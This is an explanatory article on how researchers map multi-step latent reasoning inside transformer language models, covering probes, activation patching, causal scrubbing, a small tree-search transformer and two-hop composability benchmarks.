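# Mapping multi-step and recursive reasoning inside transformer language models: methods and their validation

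## What it means to map reasoning inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers design the training procedure but don't write the computation it produces, and the numbers inside a trained model are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers how a model arrives at its outputs. One of the field's harder problems is explaining answers that depend on other answers. A model often gives such an answer without writing out any intermediate results, and researchers want to know whether it computed them internally and, if so, where and in what order.

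Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied multi-step reasoning with unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Reasoning to the correct answer, Yoko Ono, takes two steps, or hops: from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Ono. The second hop needs the result of the first. The sentence depends on Lennon, the bridge entity, but never names him. Multi-step computation that stays inside the network is called latent reasoning. A map of it would show which parts of the network identified Lennon, which parts used that result to find Ono, and what went wrong when the model answered incorrectly.

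### One question on its way through the network

The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token, so that there are eight. Each token has a position, and at each position the model holds a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as a plain encoding of the token, and then a stack of layers works on it: 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, 80 in Llama 3 70B. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it, in two moves. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as

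h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Layers only add to the vector, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything added so far. It therefore makes sense to ask what each component contributed.

Attention comes first and carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head compares the position it is updating with every position up to and including that one, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The vector at "performer" therefore contains no information about the song, which comes later, and "Imagine" is the earliest position at which the network could look up the song's performer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects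 it back. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing information and MLPs as often retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the output matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token. During it, information moves only from earlier to later layers and from earlier to later positions in the text. If a representation of Lennon first appears at layer 25 of 32, the model has seven layers left to identify his wife, and it cannot retrieve a fact about him that only layer 10 can supply.

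### What "recursive" can mean, and what there is to measure

People call a model's reasoning recursive or multi-step in three quite different situations. The Lennon question is a case of chaining several facts within a single forward pass, through layers that each run once. Some transformers instead apply the same layers again and again, so that the output of a block becomes the input of that same block. And any ordinary language model can write its steps out as text, a chain of thought, with each written token joining the input for the next forward pass. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe the written steps as a kind of external memory, which extends the computation beyond what the model's fixed number of layers allows. (There are hybrids, which feed back a vector where a chain of thought would feed back a word.)

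Writing out intermediate steps can greatly change a model's accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25 tasks with and without written steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 9% right when it had to answer immediately and 85% when it could write out steps first. On film recommendations, writing out steps lowered accuracy from 63% to 53%. Reading these steps does not replace examining the model's internals, because Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite several studies in which chains of thought did not fully match the process that produced the answer.

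Researchers look for reasoning depth, attribution paths and failure points inside the model. Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps a model carries out in sequence. A depth figure means little without the method used to measure it, because different methods can give different results. Behaviour gives the longest chain of facts the model can answer correctly without writing out the steps, the architecture gives an upper limit, and activations (the vectors inside the network during a run) give a count of the intermediate results that actually appear. An attribution path is the route by which a result reached the output, for instance from an MLP at "Imagine" through an attention head to "is". Attribution graphs show such routes for a single prompt. A failure point is the step, layer or position where the computation went wrong. The model may never have retrieved Lennon, may have retrieved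 him too late, or may have retrieved him and then looked up his birthplace instead of the requested fact. Each of these errors produces a wrong answer and needs a different repair.

### Reading an activation

The simplest reading tool is the logit lens. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of tokens. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model that reads A B C A B and should continue with C. The lens may show C entering the top twenty at layer 6 and reaching first place by the last layer. For the Lennon question, one would apply the lens at "Imagine" in each layer and look for "John" or "Lennon".

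The logit lens can fail because the output matrix fits the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to extract plausible predictions from models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. But training pushes the correction towards the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can therefore skip the intermediate results of interest here. Sharkey and colleagues add that the lens measures only a vector's direct effect on the output. The representation of Lennon affects the output indirectly, through later layers that use it. Failing to find Lennon with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent him. Patchscopes, a method that uses the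 model itself to describe an activation in words, can find entities the lens misses.

A linear probe needs training but does not depend on the output matrix. For example, researchers can collect the vectors at the last token of many song titles, label each with its performer, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the probe predicts well, either the performer is decodable from the vector, or the probe has memorized pairings such as "Imagine" and Lennon from vectors that encode only the title.

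Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave every word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same type of probe to predict these labels, which it could only do by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. They tested the method on grammatical tags and ELMo, a language model older than most transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers, which matters for claims about the layer at which a step happens. Linear probes were slightly more accurate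 on ELMo's first layer than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a controlled baseline but objects to giving each word a fixed random label. It argues that this creates an unnatural task, in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb and the best possible solution is pure memorisation. For song titles, another precaution is to test the probe only on titles left out of its training data.

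Even when a probe detects information that is really present in a model's activations, the model may not use it. Suppose an MLP's hidden vector had two entries and the matrix that reads it multiplied the second by zero. If that second entry were +1 for every Lennon song and −1 for every other song, a probe would score 100%, but the rest of the network would receive nothing from that entry. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes the general point that a direction in activation space can distinguish two prompts and still lie entirely in the subspace that all later components ignore. Only an intervention can support the claim that decodable information is causally used.

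### Changing an activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. The researcher then measures how far the output has moved from Rome towards Paris, usually by the difference between the two logits, and repeats the process for every component of interest. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, any effect concerns the landmark and not features the prompts share, such as being in English.

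The Lennon question can be paired with "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", where the performer is Beyoncé and the answer is Jay-Z. Copying the vector at "Halo" into the position of "Imagine" should make a model that reasons in two hops answer Jay-Z. But it should have the same effect on a model that has memorised a direct link from Halo to Jay-Z, because the copied vector encodes the song as well as the singer. A stricter test would copy a vector for Beyoncé from a prompt that never mentions the song, or replace only the part of the vector that a probe has tied to the performer.

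Ablation is a cruder method that overwrites an activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks how the output changes. A related technique, amnesic probing, removes only the direction that a probe found. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model wasn't using the removed information, since another copy may exist elsewhere. Some attention heads also compensate when others are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which made the ablated head look far less important than it was.

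The direction of a patch matters too. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the answer requires two components, A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one restores the answer, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. An experiment that patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit, the set of components and connections that produces the answer.

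Mehrafarin and Konstas combined reading activations with changing them. They took activations from a written chain of thought and patched them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 17% of these activations produced the right answer. A linear probe could tell them from the rest with an average score of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study also included control tasks. For each question, they then built a direction from the two groups and turned the direct prompt's last vector towards it once, which raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. This shows that changing one vector can have a large effect, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does unaided, because sorting the activations required the correct answers, the model often went on to write a few short steps, and a single direction averaged over a whole task gave no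 gain.

An intervention may also create the mechanism it appears to find. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that patched activations often fall outside the range a model produces naturally, and that they can activate circuits that are normally inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models, inactive on every test prompt, then searched for directions whose replacement gave the expected answer. On a pronoun task, with planted pathways that showed up as abnormal activity in single units, 81–100% of the successful replacements worked mainly through those pathways. Among unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on abnormal activity in single units, but about 30% did in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task when the search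 had to avoid the directions that carry the real signal. The check for abnormal activity is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Simple swaps between natural prompts therefore seem safer than directions found by optimisation, but both may still mislead.

### Six questions to ask of a map

Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for often mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. Barez and colleagues propose judging any interpretation by five criteria: whether its attributions match real causal effects, how complete it is, how stable it is, whether the parts it names are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. Multi-step reasoning adds concerns about shortcuts and the order of steps. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong.

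1. Does the task need the intermediate step? *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The answer is the United States, which a model might guess from her name alone. Biran and colleagues dropped questions that a model still got right with a piece missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

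2. Can the step be read from the activations? A probe needs a control, and a failed reading may be the tool's fault.

3. Does changing the step change the answer as predicted? Damage almost any important vector and the answer will suffer. Getting Jay-Z, specifically, is much better evidence than losing Yoko Ono.

4. Does the step come before the result that depends on it? If Ono is readable at layer 15 and Lennon only at layer 20, Lennon looks like a by-product. But a tool's first success shows only that the information had arrived by then, so an ordering that rests on readings alone is provisional.

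5. How much of the computation does the map leave out? Barez and colleagues put the share of behavioural variance that a circuit typically explains at 60–80%. The direct test is to keep the circuit, replace everything outside it with activations from a corrupted run, and see how much of the behaviour is left; benchmarks turn this into a score.

6. Does the finding repeat across prompts, seeds, models and methods? Patching results hold, strictly, only for the kind of prompt that produced them, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. A path found for Imagine may not be the path for Halo, and different methods have sometimes given different accounts of the same behaviour in the same network.

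## A small transformer that finds paths through trees

These questions are easiest to answer for a small model on an artificial task, because researchers then know every correct intermediate step and can intervene on every component. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) worked out most of the algorithm that one such model had learned. This line of research started with that study and two others from 2023 and 2024. Later work gives reasons to be cautious about applying the results to large models.

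Each tree in the study had 16 numbered nodes, joined by arrows called edges. The root has no parent, every other node has exactly one, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the edges, then names the goal (a leaf, meaning a node with no children) and the root. The model has to write out the path from the root to the goal. Here is a smaller tree of the same kind:

```
          3   (root)
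         / \
        7   1
       / \   \
      4   9   5
         / \
        2   8   (goal)
```

The prompt would list the edges 9→8, 9→2, 7→9, 7→4, 1→5, 3→7 and 3→1, followed by the goal 8 and the root 3. The correct output is 7, 9, 8. The hard part is choosing 7, because node 3 has two children and its own edges don't show which one leads to 8. The model has to work this out in a single forward pass, because it makes this choice before it has written any of the path.

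The model had six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees, shuffling the edges so that the model couldn't use their order to find the path. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the whole path correctly 99.7% of the time. Memorising can't explain this, because there are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to build and number such a tree.

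### Climbing from the goal

The model works backwards from the goal, a procedure known as backward chaining. Going up a tree is simpler than going down, because each node has only one parent and there is nothing to choose. On the small tree it goes like this:

1. Layer 1 copies the start of every edge to the position of its end. At the 9 in 7→9, the vector now holds both numbers. The same layer copies the goal, 8, to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
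2. Layer 2 compares the 8 at the last position with the ends of all the edges, matches 9→8 and copies the 9.
3. Layer 3 matches 7→9 and copies the 7.
4. Layer 4 matches 3→7 and copies the 3, which is where the path currently stands.

The last position now holds the chain 8, 9, 7, 3, and the model outputs 7. The model's next input includes this 7, and in the next forward pass it starts again from the goal to choose between 4 and 9.

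Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the heads that climb the tree. Layer 1 prepares the edges, so only layers 2 to 6 can climb, and the chain can cover at most five edges. The architecture sets this reasoning depth, so a model of the same design with L layers could climb up to L − 1 edges.

### When the path is too long

Some of the trees had much longer paths. One of the paper's own examples consists of two long branches from the root, 9:

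```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11   (goal)
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

Climbing five edges from 11 only reaches 15, which isn't far enough to determine whether to start with 1 or 7. For paths this long, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the results at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Suppose one register starts from node 6 and another from node 13. After layer 4, the last position holds 11, 10, 12, 6, the first register holds 6, 0, 15, 13, and the second holds 13, 5, 1, 9. The chains overlap at 6 and 13, so the last two layers can join them, and the model answers 1.

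Most of the registers come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Instead, each position tends to start from a particular node. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6. Whether the stored pieces fit together for a given tree therefore depends partly on chance.

The last two layers also carry out a cruder one-step lookahead, which favours children of the current node that aren't leaves. Suppose the path through the small tree has reached 7 and the choice is between 4 and 9. The two heads attend to every edge except those that leave 7. Each of these edges raises the logit of its start node and lowers the logit of its end node, and every node already on the path lowers its own logit. If each effect counts as one point, 9 gets two, because two edges leave it, and 4 gets none. The model therefore favours 9, which is correct, but the calculation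 never uses the goal. Such guesses tend to be right when the path is long, because a 16-node tree then has few other branches.

### Testing the algorithm

Linear probes support the account of layer 1. Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes on 8,000 examples to identify a full edge from the vector at its end node, and tested them on 8,000 more. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. Probes on the start node's vector reached only 0.19, as expected, since the end node comes later in the prompt.

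For the deduction heads they used causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Ordinary patching swaps in an activation that should change the answer. Causal scrubbing swaps in one that, according to the hypothesis, should make no difference. The hypothesis about layer 3 is that its head supplies the node two edges above the goal and nothing else of use. In the small tree that node is 7. So one finds a different tree in which 7 is also two edges above the goal, runs the model on it, and copies the head's output into the original run. If the head had been carrying anything else that mattered about the original tree, the swap would destroy it and performance would drop. The score is

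share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the loss, the measure of error used in training, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same logit. If the intact model had a loss of 0.1, the random one 3.5 and the scrubbed one 1.8, the hypothesis would recover half of the performance.

For paths of up to five edges, the swaps recovered close to 100%. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but swapping the heads in the last two layers made the model predict wrong answers with high confidence. This fits the account of those layers, in which they also perform other computations when the path is long.

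A score near 100% is strong evidence that a head carries nothing else important. It is weaker evidence that the model needs the head, because a head with no role would also pass. The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped one head at a time, whereas the full procedure simultaneously makes every swap the hypothesis allows, which is a much stricter test. When Redwood Research applied the full procedure to a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced, parts of their explanation recovered 84% and 88%, and the whole recovered 72%. A simple account of how a two-layer model continues repeated text recovered only 35%, and reaching 86% required adding several more pathways.

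A probe could read the expected pieces of path from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the registers' vectors with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, hardly any at five, and a large effect on longer paths, where the algorithm needs the registers. The answers didn't depend entirely on the registers, however, probably in part because of the lookahead.

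The evidence for the lookahead itself is less direct. Probes for the current node's children scored 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The description of how the heads change the logits comes from inspecting their weights.

### Learning to combine facts, very late

The tree model finds all its facts in the prompt, but a model answering the Lennon question has to recall them from its weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns to combine facts stored in its weights. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random links to others, similar to "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and some of the two-hop facts that follow from them, then tested it on two-hop questions it had not seen.

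The model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but until then it had never got more than 9.2% of the new questions right. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this kind of late generalisation grokking.

As soon as the model had fitted its training data, the logit lens could read the bridge entity at layer 5. But replacing the vector that held it had very little effect on the answer then, and the effect grew only as the model began to generalise. So early on, the model represented the bridge entity but mostly answered from memorised links between question and answer. Anyone relying on the logit lens alone would have concluded that the model was already reasoning in two hops.

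In the final circuit, the layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and the layers above look up the second. A fact that serves as the second hop therefore needs its own copy in the upper layers. This explains why, even after 2 million steps, the model could not combine the 5% of single facts that Wang and colleagues had kept out of all the two-hop training examples. The model had learned these facts, but training had never produced copies of them in the upper layers. When the upper four layers were made to share their weights with the lower four, the model did learn to combine the held-back facts, though slowly. The circuit implied that this change would help, so the result is good evidence for it.

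The time to grok depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in training. At 18 to 1, the model got 96.7% of the new questions right before it had finished fitting the training data. Pan and colleagues cite Abramov and colleagues (2025), who found that natural text often contains too few combined facts to trigger grokking, and that adding synthetic ones can make up for the shortage.

### Reading a reasoning tree from attention

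A year earlier, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, had looked for reasoning steps in pretrained models. They assumed that the correct reasoning forms a tree, with the statements a question needs at the bottom and the conclusions above them. Their tool, MechanisticProbe, averages the attention weights from the last token to each statement over heads. From these averages, a simple classifier predicts which statements the answer needs and the height of each one in the tree. A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than it does on the attention of an untrained model, and 100 is perfect.

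Hou and colleagues trained GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, for k from 1 to 8. MechanisticProbe scored between 77 and 94 at identifying the k smallest numbers and between 88 and 98 at finding the answer among them. Removing the 10% of attention heads that attended most to numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of those that attended to particular positions barely changed it. So the model uses attention to size, but the drop in accuracy doesn't establish the order of the steps, and the tree for this task has only one level above its leaves.

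They did no such test on LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from 2023, and its scores are harder to interpret. On one-step puzzles from ProofWriter, a collection of simple logic problems, the score for picking out the needed statements fell from 45 to 9 as the number of statements rose from 4 to 24, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The model presumably found the relevant statements in some way that averaged attention doesn't show. On school science questions, the same score was about 97, but the model got only 56% of the answers right. The score for the height of each statement tracked accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.71 on ProofWriter.

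### From small models to large ones

Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large language models use anything like backward chaining. Their model had two tokens for each node, one for the start of an edge and one for the end, which natural language doesn't provide. They also analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards.

Small transformers can also learn a different algorithm for nearly the same task. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer models to choose the next node on a path through graphs in which a node may have several parents. For 2,000 inputs, they traced which attention operations mattered and what information each one used. In their account, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If a node's set covers four steps, and the set of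 a node at its edge covers four more, the merged set covers eight. The reach can double with every layer, whereas a deduction head adds one edge. Brinkmann's model also merged chains, but only as a backup for long paths. It is hard to say why the models learned different algorithms, because the two set-ups differed in several ways (for instance, Saparov's models could attend to later tokens).

The lookahead may result from the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that training a simplified transformer on graphs within the reach of its layers pushes it towards a correct algorithm, while graphs beyond that reach push it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. Brinkmann's training set contained many paths longer than five edges, and the lookahead also works by counting edges.

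*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) offers the closest comparison for large language models. Its graphs are stars, with several branches of equal length. Given the end of one branch, the model has to name that branch's first node without writing anything else. In a small transformer that solved the task, attention moved back along the correct branch from layer to layer, much as in backward chaining. For the large models, the paper examines only the answers. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could solve the task with branches of up to five nodes but failed completely at six. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, solved the task with seven when it had examples in the prompt and its written reasoning was switched off.

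If each of their dozens of layers climbed one edge, these models should get much further, so they probably don't run the six-layer model's algorithm throughout their depth. However, Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single branch length, while Brinkmann's model saw short and long paths together and could build up from the easy ones. The errors do look like unfinished backward chaining. After fine-tuning, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, as if it had started from the end and stopped too soon, though the answers alone can't show that it did.

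Two studies from 2026 did examine the internals of pretrained models. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* identified attention heads involved in multi-step deduction, and removing them hurt performance far more than removing random heads. This shows that the heads matter, but it reveals much less about what each one computes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that models process logic problems in distinct stages, with specialised heads. It analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it can't show where the reasoning fails.

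Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method, doubts that anyone will ever explain large models as completely as the tree model. In a later review of the method, Shlegeris still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for, but thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy size.

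## Multi-hop questions that leave no shortcut

Outside researchers can see what most commercial models answer, but not their activations. They can still measure reasoning depth from behaviour. They ask questions that need k facts in sequence, forbid the model to write anything before its answer, and look for the largest k at which it still does better than guessing. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes such a chain as

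e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁), …, eₖ = rₖ₋₁(eₖ₋₁)

where e₀ is the entity named in the question, each r is a relation such as "performer of", eₖ is the answer, and the bridge entities lie in between. In the Lennon question, k is 2 and e₁ is Lennon.

Raw scores on multi-hop questions are hard to interpret. Asked for the spouse of a song's performer, a model will fail if it never learned who performed the song, however well it reasons. It may also succeed without reasoning if the song's title often appeared next to the spouse's name in its training data.

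### Latent composability

To separate ignorance from failed reasoning, researchers also ask for each fact on its own: who performed "Imagine", and who John Lennon's spouse is. Latent composability is the share of multi-hop questions a model gets right without written steps, counting only the questions for which it knows every fact:

latent composability = (questions with every fact known and the multi-hop answer right) / (questions with every fact known)

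Here are invented results for ten two-hop questions. The last column shows whether the first entity and the answer appear together in the training data.

| Questions | First fact | Second fact | Two-hop answer | Seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right | right | right | yes |
| 3 | right | right | right | no |
| 4, 5, 6 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7 | wrong | right | right | no |
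| 8, 9 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

The model gets four of the ten two-hop questions right, or 40%. It knows both facts for questions 1 to 6 and gets three of those right, so its latent composability is 50%. This measure excludes the fourth right answer, to question 7, which was probably a guess. But a direct link could explain the right answers to questions 1 and 2. Excluding those two questions leaves one right answer out of four, which lowers latent composability to 25%.

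Some papers instead report the compositionality gap, introduced by Press and colleagues (2023). Among questions for which a model can recall both facts, it is the share that the model answers incorrectly, so it equals one minus latent composability.

Both measures test each model on its own set of questions. A model that knows more obscure facts is also tested on combining them, which may be harder. Small differences between models therefore don't mean much.

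### Removing the shortcuts

In knowledge editing, researchers change a fact inside a trained model, but multi-hop answers that depend on the fact often fail to change with it. According to a survey by Pan and colleagues, Ju and colleagues (2024) traced many of these failures to "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity directly to the last and so bypass the edited fact. The survey also reports that removing direct shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

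Biran and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing. This catches guesses and some direct links, but it can miss a memorised answer to the whole question, because the model may not recall it from a shortened version. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore introduces a dataset, SOCRATES, that leaves out every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together during training. It would exclude the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, since many web pages mention both her and the United States. Yang and colleagues also removed cases in which a model could guess the answer or exploit a partial match.

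No such filter is perfect. Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers have to search public text instead. A search for names can also miss nicknames and translations.

On SOCRATES, the best models reached a latent composability of 80% when the bridge entity was a country and only 5% when it was a year. The bridge in the Johansson question is a year, 1984. A question about the national anthem of the country where a particular dam stands would have a country as its bridge.

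The measure counts only questions whose separate facts the model knows, so missing knowledge can't explain the contrast. Models also combined facts much more reliably when they wrote out the steps, so failing to understand the question can't explain it either. Guessing may explain a little of it, because a person's name often suggests a country but hardly ever a year of birth. A model that guesses the bridge correctly can get the answer without retrieving the first fact. The filters should limit such cases but may not remove all of them.

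Yang and colleagues also looked inside some models and found a representation of the bridge entity more often for question types with higher latent composability. This suggests that the difficulty with years comes partly from the first hop, but it doesn't explain why models retrieve countries more readily.

The most plausible explanation is that training text often uses a country as an intermediate step, from a person or a company to a language, a currency or a head of state, but rarely goes from someone's year of birth to an event of the same year. The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained could use a fact as a second hop only if the training data had used it that way, and large models may have a milder form of the same limitation. SOCRATES doesn't test this, and testing it on real facts would be hard because nobody controls which facts a model has seen together.

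### Invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, got that control by making up the facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They created 693 such chains and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. For 450 chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. Every question appeared in 30 wordings.

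The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which would reveal even a slight preference for the right city. The loss was nearly the same for the right answers as for answers shuffled between questions.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two repairs on Llama. First, they trained the first fact in each pair into the lower layers only and the second into the layers above, because a fact stored in a late layer can't feed one stored in an earlier layer. The loss improved slightly but stayed close to chance. Bad ordering could not by itself reduce accuracy to chance, since about half of the pairs would be in the right order if facts were stored in random layers. The second repair added a training signal that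 rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but not for new ones.

Composition without written steps did work in three other conditions, which are not equally good evidence of reasoning.

In the first, both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, and Llama answered some of the test questions correctly. It did about as well when a few sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies separated the two facts, and worse when facts about three other couples came between them. With ten other couples, it did no better than chance, though the loss still indicated some learning. But Balesni and colleagues point out that such documents also train the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. SOCRATES was designed to exclude this kind of link, so the result is weak evidence for two-hop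 reasoning.

In the second condition, the model was not fine-tuned, and the prompt contained the facts in random order, mixed with ten unrelated chains. Success here shows that the model can link two facts when it doesn't have to recall either one.

The third condition is the most informative. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for instance who created her favourite language (Martin Odersky). Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If all of these correct answers came from questions whose real fact the model knew, its latent composability was about 31%. The model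 can't have read about Odersky and a fictional person in the same document, so memorised text can't explain the result.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference, and they left the cause open. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found suggests one reason: second-hop facts must be available in the upper layers, and long pretraining may put real facts there while brief fine-tuning does not. However, the first repair trained the invented second facts into higher layers than the first facts and still failed, so placement can't fully explain the failure. Balesni and colleagues suspect that learning to output "Hay" gives the model a representation that doesn't work as input for looking up facts about Hay. A real entity such as Scala has appeared in both roles many times. Testing the reverse arrangement, with a real first fact and an invented second one, would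 help, but the paper doesn't include it.

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse* and drew a more negative conclusion than the later one. The later version argues that good scores on real facts may come from memorised links, and that complete failure on invented facts may come from the artificial way the model learned them. A positive result therefore needs evidence that the model never saw the two ends of the chain together, and a negative result needs a check that the model also can't combine facts it learned in the ordinary way.

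### Real facts that nobody would write down together

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to ask questions so arbitrary that no document is likely to contain the answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026), in a post on how well recent models chain two or three real facts without writing out the steps, did this by using numbers as bridges. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Longer questions add hops, for example by using a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, then asking for that state's motto.

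Greenblatt chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that a question about the 17th president's birthday is barely a two-hop question.

Latent composability requires selecting questions separately for each model, which he did not do. But Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge makes little difference for strong models, though it might for weaker ones.

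GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Two models from 2025 did much better, especially when the prompt continued after the question with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

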